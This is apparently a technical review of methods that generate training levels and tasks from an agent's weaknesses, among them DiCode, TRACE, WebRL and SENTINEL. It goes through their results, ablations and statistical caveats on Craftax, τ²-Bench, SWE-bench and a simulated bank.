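A level can become a parent only if the agent succeeds on it at least half the time and on each of its offspring less than a quarter of the time. DiCode chooses among the eligible levels at random, with probability proportional to learnability. If three levels have success rates of 50%, 75% and 90%, their chances are about 47%, 36% and 17%. When the agent fails on a new level, the parent stays eligible and the model can try a different extension. Once the agent succeeds on the new level at least a quarter of the time, the parent is no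 longer eligible. The new level can become a parent itself when the agent's success rate on it reaches 50%.

### From level 112 to level 143

The goal of level 112 was to make iron armour and go down to the dungeon on the next floor. The agent started with exactly the iron and coal it needed, close to a crafting table and a furnace. Mitsides and colleagues describe the agent's competence on this level as high, and the selection rule implies a success rate of at least 50%. In response, the model removed most of this help.

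| | Level 112 | Level 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make iron armour and enter the dungeon | The same, plus collect coal and iron and place a table and furnace |
| Starting items | 3 iron, 3 coal, stone pickaxe | 5 wood, 5 stone, wooden pickaxe |
| Table and furnace | Already in place | The agent must build them |
| Iron ore | Extra ore at a fixed position | Natural deposits only |
| Zombies | 30% of the normal rate | Normal rate |
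| Skeletons | 10% of the normal rate | 50% of the normal rate |

The prompt specifies only one main change at a time, but this is a big step. The description also leaves out the stone pickaxe, which the agent has to make first because a wooden one can't mine iron. The level is still solvable because the starting wood and stone are enough for the table, the furnace and the stone pickaxe. The description also specifies at least one piece of coal, although iron armour takes three.

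A much later level, 532, targeted fighting, which, according to its description, the agent had neglected in the parent level. The agent started on the dungeon floor and had to enter the Gnomish Mines below and defeat a gnome warrior. In the description, two warriors stand near the ladder at the centre of the map, where the agent arrives. However, the program leaves the ladder where the game randomly places it, so the agent may arrive far from both warriors, although the game also creates gnomes on that floor by itself. A program that runs without errors can still produce a level that differs from its description, and the next success rate then measures performance on a different task from the one described.

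### Results in Craftax

Mitsides and colleagues trained agents for 2 billion steps with eight random seeds and tested them on 1,024 new worlds. The baselines used the same network and learning algorithm. One trained on the ordinary game with no curriculum. The others chose among the game's random maps using prioritised level replay, sampling for learnability or domain randomisation. The table shows the highest baseline result in each row.

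| | DiCode | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 48.6 | 41.6 |
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

DiCode's return was 17% higher, but its agents still earned only about a fifth of the 226 points available from all the achievements. DiCode's advantage is clearest on the lower floors. Its agents defeated a gnome warrior in nearly half of the games in which they reached the mines. If the best baseline had done equally well after reaching the mines, it would have defeated one in about 4% of all its games. Its actual rate was 0%, which suggests that DiCode's agents were better equipped or better at fighting, in addition to reaching the mines more often.

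Ordinary training with no curriculum had the highest return of the baselines. Sampling for learnability did no better, though it had worked well in JaxNav. The baselines could choose only the layout of the terrain, and every game still started on the top floor with no equipment. An agent that rarely survives long enough to meet gnomes gets little practice against them on any map. Sampling for learnability also used some of its 2 billion steps on the rollouts that measure levels.

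The comparison gives both methods the same number of game steps but not the same computing time. On the same hardware, DiCode took about 32 hours and ordinary training took 9, mainly because DiCode has to compile new code throughout training. DiCode also needed four additional graphics processors to run the language model. Mitsides and colleagues didn't test how much ordinary training would have improved if it had also run for 32 hours.

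### How much did the profile contribute?

No experiment removed only the profile from the prompt. The closest variant, open-loop, removed both summaries and the parent level's description, and had the model pick a skill at random. The table shows this and the other variants, each run with five random seeds.

| Variant | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.4 |
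| Language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.9 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.4 |
| Model can set goals only | 42.8 |
| Open-loop | 41.1 |

The open-loop version did about as well as ordinary training, so the generated levels didn't help without information about the agent. But that information could have come from the parent level alone. According to the prompt, the parent represents what the agent can do fairly reliably, so a model given "make iron armour with everything provided" can generate a sensible next step without any success rates. To measure what the profile adds, the researchers would need to keep the chosen parents and delete only the two summaries.

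Worlds designed without feedback did help in EnvGen. The open-loop instructions may explain the difference, since a skill picked at random from all nine floors of Craftax will often be far too hard for the agent.

Choosing parents at random lowered return by only 2.1 points, because the model still received both summaries and could write useful levels for the early game. But success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%, and against archers from 11.2% to 0.1%. The deeper achievements seem to depend on a long series of levels, each building on something the agent has nearly mastered.

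Even with the profile and the chosen parents, a model that could set goals but not change the starting conditions or rules produced a return only 1.2 points above ordinary training. The model therefore had to both identify a weakness and make the skill attainable, for example by giving the agent the iron it needed.

Mitsides and colleagues also report that the average success rate on the training levels stayed near 50%, and take this to mean that the difficulty matched the agent's ability. But as with the address changes, the average could combine levels that the agent always solves with levels that it never solves. Replay also favours levels with success rates near 50%, so the average doesn't show how well the language model judged the difficulty of its new levels.

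In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more closely what such a prompt should contain. They trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to plan routes for several characters across a grid so that none collided or fell into a hole. The model also designed its own training. After each round of GRPO, it received a prompt listing how often it had failed in each way at each grid size. It then set how many puzzles of each size to generate, how many holes they contained and how often one character had to wait for another.

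After training on puzzles with two characters, the model found valid routes in 51.7% of puzzles with three, compared with 40.4% when the generator's settings were random. The best prompt combined the failure counts with general advice, a record of earlier settings and their results, and an explanation of the reward. Chen and colleagues tested six combinations, all of which included the failure counts, so this experiment doesn't isolate the value of the profile either. They found that the successful redesigns relied on evidence of failures and kept settings that already worked. The trained model also chose better settings than the original Qwen3-4B, which suggests that learning the task made it better at identifying where it needed more training.

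## Customer-service and coding agents: one training environment per missing capability

The route-planning puzzles in *From Trainee to Trainer* allow only a few kinds of failure, such as a collision or a fall into a hole, so software can count them. A customer-service agent can fail in far more ways, and nobody has a complete list. In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had a language model read an agent's rollouts and identify the capabilities it lacked. A language model then wrote a separate training environment for each one.

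Kang and colleagues at Stanford tested the method mainly on the benchmark *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025). In it, the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up and change records, while following a written company policy. The team used its 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Their main agent, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, solved 54 of the 164 tasks before training.

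### Finding the missing capabilities

Kang and colleagues define a capability as one or more actions that an agent must perform to solve some subset of the tasks. For example, finding the right customer's record is a capability because an agent must do it before canceling a flight or changing a seat. By this definition, an agent that solves a task has used every capability the task requires.

The analysis starts with rollouts from the untrained agent. In the discovery pass, a language model reads the tool calls, their results and the agent's replies, and lists candidate capabilities with fixed names and descriptions. In the labelling passes, it rereads every rollout and labels each candidate "not applicable" if the task didn't need the capability, "present" if the agent used it, or "lacking" if the task needed it but the agent didn't use it.

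Software then calculates each candidate capability's error rate, which is the share of rollouts labelled "lacking" among those where the capability applies, separately for failed and successful rollouts. The contrast is the error rate in failures minus the error rate in successes. A candidate stays on the list only if its contrast is at least 20 percentage points and the agent lacked the capability in at least 10% of all failed rollouts.

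Suppose an agent fails in 100 rollouts and succeeds in 50. The table applies the two cut-offs to four invented candidates.

| Candidate | Lacking in failures | Lacking in successes | Contrast | Share of all failures | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking eligibility | 30 of 50 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 40 points | 30% | Yes |
| Repeating the request back | 45 of 50 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 points | 45% | No |
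| Converting currencies | 6 of 8 (75%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 75 points | 6% | No |
| Splitting a group booking | 15 of 15 (100%) | Never applicable | Undefined | 15% | Unclear |

### What the contrast removes

The agent fails to repeat the request back to the customer just as often when it succeeds as when it fails, so the tasks evidently don't require this step. Counting only failures would have made it look like the agent's worst weakness. Strictly, the error rate in successes should always be zero, because an agent can't solve a task without an action the task requires. A high rate means the labels are wrong or the candidate isn't really a capability. Kang and colleagues add that when an agent seems to lack something everywhere, the cause is often an ambiguous task or a labelling error, which training can't fix.

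An agent can have a moderate error rate in its successful runs because it got lucky. For example, an agent that cancels tickets without checking the policy will still succeed whenever the policy allows the cancellation.

The contrast does not protect against broken tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, has since fixed many tasks in both domains. If the answer key is wrong, a correct agent always fails. A language model diagnosing the failure may then label the agent's tool calls as errors because they differ from the key. This raises the error rate in failures but not in successes, so the contrast increases.

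The last row of the table shows another drawback. An agent that has never split a group booking can't have solved any task that requires it, so its error rate in successes is zero divided by zero. The paper gives no rule for this case. If the software treats the missing rate as zero, the contrast is 100 points and the capability stays, but if it requires both rates, it discards the capability even though lacking it accounts for 15% of the failures.

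A single labelling error could also decide whether a capability is kept. Suppose the model wrongly marks one successful rollout as requiring a group booking to be split. If it labels the capability "lacking" in that rollout, the error rate in successes becomes one out of one, the contrast drops to zero and the capability is rejected. If it labels the capability "present", the contrast is 100 points. Kang and colleagues repeat the labelling several times and keep only the candidates that pass consistently, which would probably eliminate a candidate whose result depends on one label.

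This problem mostly doesn't affect broad capabilities, because the agent shows them at least some of the time. The risk is greatest for narrow skills with a success rate of zero, like the partial refunds in the customer-service example.

### Four weaknesses and ten analyses

On τ²-Bench, the analysis settled on four capabilities. The examples in the table come from the agent's failed rollouts.

| Capability | Example of a failure |
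|---|---|
| Structured data reasoning | The agent reads the wrong cabin's price from a list of flights, so the booking fails |
| Tool-calling precision | The customer wants a refund to a credit card, but the agent enters a gift card |
| Multi-step task completion | The agent should cancel two reservations and change a third, but stops after the first |
| Precondition verification | The agent cancels a basic economy ticket without checking whether the policy allows it |

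In ten analyses, the first, third and fourth capabilities passed the cut-offs every time, and tool-calling precision passed eight times. Kang and colleagues repeated only the labelling, using the same list of candidates each time. The results therefore show that the model applies the labels consistently, but a new discovery pass might have divided the failures differently.

The categories also overlap. If an agent fails to check a condition before the first step of a long request and then never reaches the second step, that one failure counts towards two capabilities. Adding up the shares for the four capabilities would therefore overstate how many failures they explain.

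### A generated environment for each capability

For each capability, a language model receives a description of the capability, examples of the failures and an account of correct behaviour. It then writes a program that can generate any number of practice tasks. For structured data reasoning, the program creates a database of flights or products, a customer with existing bookings or orders, and a request the agent can meet only by finding and comparing the right records. A random seed determines the details, so each seed gives a different task and the agent can't succeed by memorising answers.

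The program uses the same tools as τ²-Bench, with the same names and inputs, but new data. It generates a correct solution for each task and, after the conversation, compares the final database with the one that solution produces. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer the right information. If the task calls for a change to the database, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the change and the information are both right, 0.3 if only the change is right, and 0 otherwise. The partial reward lets GRPO compare rollouts in a group even when none fully succeeds.

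The language model is instructed to produce tasks that the untrained agent solves about 30% to 60% of the time and that yield differing rewards in more than 60% of groups. The published code for the Scaling Intelligence lab's *TRACE* accepts success rates from 20% to 60%.

Like the success-rate filter in SwS, these checks catch some broken environments, but an acceptable success rate doesn't prove that the program rewards the right behaviour. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) studied this problem in generated websites. When agents trained on unchecked sites, faults in the sites accounted for most of their recorded failures. Verifying the sites sharply reduced such failures.

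### Separate adapters and a gate

Kang and colleagues train a low-rank adapter for each capability instead of retraining the whole model. An adapter is a set of additional weights that modifies the model's behaviour. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it to give W + BA. If W is 2,000 by 2,000 and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Each TRACE adapter has about 1.6 billion parameters, compared with 30.5 billion in the model.

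The result is four adapters, each trained with GRPO in its own environment. The agent needs a way to choose between them. In the first version of TRACE, the original model read the customer's request and a description and example of each capability, then picked one adapter for the whole conversation. This agent solved 77 of the 164 tasks.

One description in the published example prompt recommends the policy-checking adapter for "frustrated, stressed, or disappointed customers with product complaints", but a customer's mood has little to do with whether a policy needs checking. The description may be based on which benchmark tasks each adapter solved. If so, it would give the agent an advantage on those specific tasks.

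A revised version replaces the prompt with a gate. At each layer of the model, a small function assigns every adapter a weight based on the internal representation of the current token, and the model uses the adapter with the largest weight for that token. The agent can therefore switch adapters in the middle of a conversation, for example when it moves from comparing fares to entering a payment method. The team trained only the gate, keeping the model and the adapters frozen, so that the combined model better predicted the agent's side of recorded conversations. They added a penalty to keep the gate from sending nearly everything to one adapter. With the gate, the agent solved 79 tasks, only two more than before.

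### Results in customer service

The table compares the revised version of TRACE with other ways of improving the same model. The training methods had matched budgets, except that the agent trained on one targeted capability had only a quarter of the training steps.

| Method | Tasks solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54 | 32.9% |
| General-purpose demonstrations | 53 | 32.3% |
| Direct GRPO on τ²-Bench | 62 | 37.8% |
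| General-purpose synthetic environments | 63 | 38.4% |
| Optimised prompt, no training | 65 | 39.6% |
| One targeted capability | 66 | 40.3% |
| Four targeted capabilities, one adapter | 67 | 40.9% |
| Four targeted capabilities, separate adapters and gate | 79 | 48.2% |

TRACE's overall lead is probably real. In a repeat with more random answers and three seeds, the full TRACE method averaged 46.1%, compared with 38.0% for the optimised prompt and 36.4% for direct GRPO. TRACE's 95% confidence interval did not overlap with either of the others, although the intervals don't account for the choice of test tasks. The repeat left out the general-purpose environments.

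The prompt method worked surprisingly well. The team added descriptions of the four capabilities to the agent's prompt, and an optimiser called GEPA rewrote them to raise the pass rate. The agent then solved 11 more tasks, almost as many as it gained from training on one capability. Some of these capabilities therefore can't have been missing entirely. The agent may have been able to check a policy, for example, but often failed to do so without a reminder.

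### How much of the gain came from targeting?

Kang and colleagues compare one targeted environment with general-purpose synthetic environments and conclude that diagnosing missing capabilities works better. The difference is three tasks out of 164. The targeted result also comes from the best of the four adapters, and choosing the best one by its test score favours lucky results. However, that adapter had much less training.

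A larger difference wouldn't settle the question either, because the general-purpose environments were built without reference to τ²-Bench. They lack its tools and don't concentrate on airlines and shops. TRACE's environments, by contrast, provide practice with the benchmark's own tools whichever capability they target. The general-purpose demonstrations differ from TRACE even more, because they also replace reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

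Direct GRPO used the right tools but didn't adjust the difficulty of its tasks. As with Liang and colleagues' mathematics problems, TRACE's advantage could therefore come from better-matched difficulty, or from its partial rewards.

A fair control would use the same generator, tools and difficulty checks but choose capabilities at random. The appendices contain no such experiment. The team could have used conditional reasoning and numerical reasoning, which were often considered in the analysis but rarely selected. Training on environments for these would have shown whether the choice of capability matters.

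The nearest substitute is a transfer test on ToolSandBox, a benchmark of 129 scenarios in which an agent uses tools such as phone settings and reminders. It scores each rollout from 0 to 1 on how closely it follows the required steps. The analysis found two missing capabilities there, recovering from permission errors and working out dates. The table compares agents trained to address the weaknesses found on ToolSandBox with agents trained to address those found on τ²-Bench.

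| Training | Average score | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.411 | 19 |
| TRACE for τ²-Bench | 0.482 | 20 |
| Direct GRPO on ToolSandBox | 0.519 | 22 |
| TRACE for ToolSandBox | 0.552 | 26 |

Training for the other benchmark's weaknesses produced half of the gain in the average score, but only one of the seven additional perfect scores. This suggests that general practice with tools helps an agent get further into a task, while practice on its specific weaknesses helps it finish. However, the comparison changes both the tools and the capabilities being trained, so it can't separate their effects.

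The τ²-Bench results also show that most of TRACE's lead depends on how it combines what the agent has learned. With all four environments but only one adapter, the agent solved 67 tasks, four more than with general-purpose environments. Separate adapters and the gate added another 12, three quarters of the 16-task lead.

Training on several environments at once may push a single adapter toward conflicting changes. Merging the four finished adapters into one also worked poorly, producing an agent that solved 65 tasks. But four adapters have four times as many trainable parameters as one. An agent with four adapters trained on general-purpose environments, and a gate to combine them, might have come much closer to TRACE's result, but nobody trained one. The diagnosis could still be useful for deciding how to divide the training between adapters, which is a different benefit from choosing better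 tasks.

### Diagnosis on the test tasks

The agent never trains on τ²-Bench tasks, but the diagnosis almost certainly uses the test tasks. TRACE analyses failed rollouts from τ²-Bench's airline and retail domains, and the reported pass rates cover all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, which leaves no others for the analysis. The generator also receives the failed rollouts, and in the published example it sets the mix of task types by how often the agent failed on each.

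The four capabilities are therefore the ones that matter most for these 164 tasks, and another set of airline and retail requests might expose different weaknesses. This reliance on the test tasks is much milder than in EE-MCP, where the agent trained on demonstrations of them. The baselines don't seem to have been stricter about separating training from testing. GEPA optimised its prompt for the pass rate on τ²-Bench, and direct GRPO trained the agent in the benchmark itself.

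Separate tasks do exist. The documentation in MLT-OSS's *τ²-Bench*, a copy of the benchmark's code, describes standard training and test splits for every domain, and Wang and colleagues kept the test tasks out of task generation when they tried SENTINEL on the same two domains. *MintAct* (2026) also generates environments for individual capabilities, though for agents that operate phones and computers. It goes further by setting aside entire groups of capabilities for testing, so an agent can do well on those only if its practice carries over to capabilities it hasn't trained on.

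### Coding agents

The team avoided the overlap on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which the agent must change a project's code so that it passes a set of tests. They used SWE-smith, a separate collection of coding tasks, for both the diagnosis and the generated environments. They trained three adapters and repeated the experiment with a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

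| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0% | 68.0% |
| General-purpose demonstrations | 30.2% | 68.4% |
| Optimised prompt | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| SWE-RL | 32.6% | 70.4% |
| One targeted capability | 36.6% | 71.0% |
| TRACE | 41.0% | 73.2% |

Training the weaker model on a single targeted capability produced 10.6 of the 15 points gained by the full method, a larger share than on τ²-Bench. That alone beat SWE-RL, a reinforcement learning method designed for software engineering, by 4 points, or 20 issues. The full method beat SWE-RL by 42 issues, which is nearly three standard errors if the two runs count as independent samples. This is the best evidence for TRACE as a whole, because the diagnosis didn't involve the test tasks. It still doesn't isolate the effect of targeting, since here too there was no agent trained on randomly chosen capabilities.

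The stronger model gained only 5.2 points, but it also had fewer failures to correct. TRACE reduced failures by about 20% for the weaker model and 16% for the stronger one. The reductions on τ²-Bench were similar, at 23% and 18%, with the stronger model's score rising from 50.0% to 59.1%. With the stronger model, however, TRACE solved only 14 more of the 500 coding issues than SWE-RL, a difference of about one standard error.

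## Tool-using agents: new tasks from each task's record of passes and failures

Kang and colleagues diagnosed their agent once, before training, and sorted its weaknesses into four broad capabilities. A diagnosis like this goes out of date as the agent improves, and a broad capability can hide large differences between tasks. SENTINEL, a method Wang and colleagues developed for customer-service agents, builds its profile from the agent's passes and failures on each training task. It updates the profile throughout training and uses it to choose what kind of task to write next.

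### WebRL: new web tasks from failed ones

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already generated tasks from an agent's failures during training. Its agents operated five websites, including a map, a code-hosting service and an online shop. In each of eight training phases, GPT-4o received examples of tasks the agent had failed and wrote new ones of similar difficulty. One filter removed tasks the websites don't support, such as checking the weather on the map. Another kept only tasks on which the agent's value network estimated its chance of success at between 0.05 and 0.75. The agent trained on 500 new tasks per phase.

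GPT-4o was given the failed tasks but not the agent's attempts at them, so it had no record of what had gone wrong. The new tasks had no answer key, so Qi and colleagues trained a language model to judge the agent's attempts. Its judgments matched human labels about 79% of the time, which means roughly one reward in five was probably wrong.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 20.6% of the test tasks after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 42.4% after WebRL. When it trained only on the first phase's tasks, it ended roughly 8 to 10 points lower. New tasks clearly helped, but no control used new tasks written without drawing on failures, so the tasks may not have needed to come from failures.

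### Four ways to write the next task

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the simulated bank that is the hardest of SENTINEL's three test domains. The agent talks to a simulated customer and has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules and some of the agent's own tools. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. The best model at the time solved 25.5% of the 97 tasks. Even with the necessary documents in the prompt, no model solved more than 39.7%, so searching was only part of the difficulty.

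SENTINEL's agent attempts each task in groups of eight tries. A task counts as mastered when every try in its latest group passes, and as never solved after two groups with no passes. Tasks in between are called frontier tasks. Kimi-K3, an open model from Moonshot, reads the agent's rollouts and plans new tasks based on the status of the old ones.

Suppose a customer has lost a debit card, and the bank's rules require the agent to freeze the card before closing it. (Closing cards without freezing them first was one of the agent's most frequent mistakes.) The table gives an invented example of each kind of new task, based on the instructions Kimi-K3 received.

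| Status of the old task | Kind of new task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered | Harder variant with the same rule | The customer has two similar cards and says which one is missing only when asked |
| Never solved | Easier variant that isolates the failed step | The customer has one card and no other requests |
| Frontier | New task with the same failure mode | A different customer insists that the agent close the card immediately |
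| No task covers the rule | Exploration | A customer wants to add a joint holder to an account |

The easier variants are for cases like the partial refunds, where the agent never succeeds. Before planning one, Kimi-K3 has to decide whether the failures come from the agent or from a flaw in the task. If the answer key contradicts the bank's records, for example, an easier variant would be pointless.

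For a frontier task, Kimi-K3 compares a failed rollout with the correct actions and describes the failure mode by giving the situation, the right response and the agent's mistake. It found 47 failure modes in banking in the first 29 rounds of task generation. In one, a customer miscalculates cash back and insists on the wrong figure, and the agent gives in and files a dispute. That failure mode is much narrower than the capabilities in TRACE, such as precondition verification. Kimi-K3 does the same analysis for tasks that the agent used to pass but now fails on every attempt, which suggests that the agent has forgotten something.

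Exploration is meant to find weaknesses that the existing tasks can't reveal. Kimi-K3 receives a list of the bank's documents, with the number of training tasks that have used each one, and proposes situations from the neglected areas.

### An audit with nine wrong fees

Wang and colleagues follow one banking task through training. A customer with three checking accounts asks the agent to check the cash-machine fees for November. The accounts contain nine errors under different fee schedules, and the agent has to credit each account with the correct amount. The agent passed one of its first eight attempts. In the failed rollout that Kimi-K3 analysed, the agent found most of the errors but missed one on a $400 foreign withdrawal, for which the bank had charged $15 instead of the correct 3% fee of $12.

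Kimi-K3 named the failure mode "incomplete multi-item audit" and wrote a task with a new customer, who also has three accounts. The customer first points out an obvious mistake, a $3 fee charged twice, then asks the agent to check all the fees. An agent that tends to stop early will correct the obvious mistake and miss the others, such as a $20 charge on a $600 foreign withdrawal, where the 3% fee should be $18.

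On the new task, the agent passed five to seven of the eight attempts in each group, and it mastered the task at training step 44. On the original task, it passed five attempts in the next group and four in the one after. Kimi-K3 later found a different mistake on the original task: the agent was miscounting one account's free withdrawals. This led to a chain of three more tasks, on which the agent passed three or four of eight attempts. By step 42, however, it was passing only two of eight attempts on the original task, which is hardly distinguishable from the single pass at the start. The example therefore shows how SENTINEL finds successive mistakes more clearly than it shows lasting improvement.

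### More work for the productive paths

SENTINEL divides the work of task generation among the four paths according to their results. A new task is a hit if it produces a mixed group. If h of a path's last n completed tasks were hits, with n at most 30, its hit rate is

(h + 2) / (n + 4).

A path with a higher hit rate gets a larger share of the new tasks. The rate is calculated after adding two hits and four tasks to each path's record, which gives an untested path a rate of 50% and stops one or two lucky tasks from deciding its share. By round 29 in banking, the frontier path had 27 hits in 30 tasks, for a rate of 29/34, or 85%. Exploration had four hits in five tasks, for a rate of 6/9, or 67%, but the software allows at most one exploration task every three rounds.

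The table covers the first 45 training steps in banking. The first column counts the times Kimi-K3 tried to build a task.

| Path | Attempts to build | Accepted | Used in training | Produced a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 54 | 50 | 36 | 28 (78%) |
| Easier | 18 | 15 | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Harder | 35 | 26 | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| Exploration | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 (67%) |

Kimi-K3 often misjudged difficulty. The agent failed every first attempt on six of the 14 easier variants and passed every first attempt on seven of the 22 harder ones. The frontier path has an advantage here because it starts from tasks of roughly the right difficulty and is meant to preserve that difficulty.

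The hit rate measures whether the agent can learn from a path's tasks, not whether they improve its test results. A path whose tasks the agent could solve only by guessing would have a high hit rate, for the same reason that a coin toss has high learnability.

The software chooses among the finished tasks by a separate rule. Generated tasks can make up at most 0.5 + 0.5(p₀ − 0.5) of the training groups, where p₀ is the agent's early success rate on the original tasks. This limit rises with p₀ because an agent that already solves most of the original tasks has less to learn from them. For example, a success rate of 80% gives a limit of 65%. Within this limit, the software picks tasks with probability proportional to learnability and drops any that the agent has mastered.

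### Checks before a task enters training

A faulty task could look like a weakness and lead to more faulty tasks. SENTINEL therefore builds each banking task in four steps:

1. **Rules.** Kimi-K3 searches the bank's documents for the rules that decide the case and quotes them. A program checks that every quotation appears word for word in the documents.
2. **Database.** Kimi-K3 writes the customer's records and lists the facts the task depends on, such as that an account the customer wants to close has a balance of $0. A program checks these facts against the records.
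3. **Solution.** The software carries out the correct actions on the database and returns any errors to Kimi-K3 for correction.
4. **Review.** Kimi-K3 reads the finished task with the full documents and rejects it if, for example, the rules allow a second outcome or the customer's script gives away the answer.

Of 114 attempts in the banking run, 97 produced an acceptable task. The first three steps make an unsolvable task unlikely, but they can't establish that the solution follows the bank's rules. Only the review checks that, and a model that misread a rule when writing the task may misread it again during the review. Kimi-K3 also rejects failure modes whose correct response doesn't change the database, such as explaining a rule to the customer.

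Wang and colleagues replayed 2,572 failed rollouts and found that some of the original banking tasks were also faulty, because no correct agent could pass them. In some, the tool for closing an account saved an optional reason in the database, but the answer key had none, so an agent that gave a reason failed. Wang and colleagues corrected the tasks and graded every method with the corrections, so their results are comparable with one another but not with those of Shi and colleagues.

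### Results in banking, retail and airline service

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned all the agents on demonstrations. The control then trained with GRPO on the original training tasks, while SENTINEL added generated tasks to them. The test tasks were kept out of both training and task generation, whereas in TRACE the tasks used for diagnosis and testing overlapped. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5 models with 27 and 9 billion parameters for banking and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the retail and airline tasks of τ²-Bench.

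| | Banking, 27B | Banking, 9B | Retail, 4B | Airline, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% | 9.2% | 73.3% | 56.2% |
| After demonstrations | 48.3% | 39.2% | 75.8% | 68.8% |
| GRPO on a fixed pool | 55.8% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| SENTINEL | 60.8% | 47.5% | 88.3% | 81.2% |
| Advantage over GRPO | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 3.3 points | 5.0 points |

In banking, most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, which added 23.3 points for the larger model, compared with 7.5 for GRPO and another 5 for SENTINEL. Three of the four SENTINEL agents also did better than Kimi-K3, which passed 53.3% of runs in banking, 82.5% in retail and 75.0% in airline. This is possible because building a task is easier than solving one. Kimi-K3 can read the rules when it writes a task, but the agent has to find them while talking with a customer who may argue.

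SENTINEL also produced more mixed groups in every domain. The banking figures are for the larger model.

| Share of mixed groups | Banking | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on a fixed pool | 57.7% | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| SENTINEL, all tasks | 61.2% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| SENTINEL, original tasks | 59.1% | 60.2% | 44.8% |
| SENTINEL, generated tasks | 63.9% | 77.5% | 73.3% |

Generated tasks increased the share of mixed groups (those with both passes and failures) most in the airline domain, where the control agent passed every attempt in 45.3% of its groups. But a larger increase didn't come with a larger gain in the test. SENTINEL's share of mixed groups was 13.7 points higher than the control's in airline and only 3.5 points higher in banking, yet its pass rate was 5 points higher in both.

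The agent also got better at the generated tasks. Between a task's first group of attempts and its latest, the average pass rate rose by 5 points in banking, to 43%, and by 21 points in both retail and airline, to 70% and 78%. These figures probably overstate the learning, because SENTINEL stops using a generated task once the agent passes all eight attempts, so a lucky group can become the last one recorded.

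### Six more passes out of 120

The banking test has 40 tasks, and the agent attempted each one three times. It passed 73 of 120 runs with SENTINEL and 67 of 120 with GRPO, a difference of five points. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 6.4 points, which is larger than the difference.

Three runs on one task aren't independent, because an agent tends to fail a hard task every time. *evalci* (2026) notes that accounting for repeated runs can more than triple the standard error. With three runs per task, the factor can't exceed √3, which would raise the standard error here to 11 points. But both agents faced the same tasks, and in such cases *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes the shared variation in difficulty. That comparison needs the results for each task.

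Chance would still matter if the 40 tasks were the only ones of interest. If half of them always gave the same result and each agent passed each of the others 50% of the time, the difference between two equally good agents would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, also found variation when they ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

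Wang and colleagues also report the best checkpoint for each trained model, the saved version with the highest score on the test tasks. They saved a checkpoint every two training steps. If an agent stopped improving and each of 20 checkpoints had a standard error of 3 points, its best score would be nearly 6 points above its true pass rate on average. The control had the same advantage, so this doesn't necessarily favour SENTINEL, but both agents would probably score lower on new tasks. SENTINEL also reached a higher pass rate than GRPO in all four settings when scores were averaged over five consecutive checkpoints, which reduces the effect of luck.

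Across the four settings, SENTINEL had 17 more passes in 440 runs, a difference of 3.9 points, or about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent. The consistent direction makes a real advantage likely, but its size is uncertain and could be much smaller than five points. The test runs also don't measure how much the result would change if the whole training process were repeated. Qi and colleagues trained WebRL with four random seeds, and results varied more between seeds when the curriculum generated new tasks than when the tasks were fixed.

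### Removing parts of the method

Wang and colleagues compared eight versions of training the 27B model in banking, including plain GRPO and the full method. The last column gives each pass rate as a number of runs.

| Training | Pass rate | Runs passed out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the original tasks | 55.8% | 67 |
| SENTINEL without diagnosis | 55.8% | 67 |
| Tasks generated once, before training | 56.7% | 68 |
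| Tasks reused from an earlier SENTINEL run | 56.7% | 68 |
| 100 untargeted tasks, no original tasks | 57.5% | 69 |
| 486 untargeted tasks, no original tasks | 58.3% | 70 |
| SENTINEL with the frontier path only | 60.0% | 72 |
| Full SENTINEL | 60.8% | 73 |

The whole table spans only six runs, so the ranking is unreliable. The training groups' outcomes are more informative about why a version might do better or worse.

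In the version without diagnosis, Kimi-K3 still wrote easier, harder or similar tasks, but without seeing the agent's rollouts or any analysis of them. After step 15, about half of the groups on these tasks were mixed, compared with 57% to 69% for SENTINEL's generated tasks. Diagnosis therefore seems to help Kimi-K3 write tasks that the agent sometimes fails. It is harder to tell whether diagnosis also helps by directing practice to the right rules, because the two versions differed in both respects.

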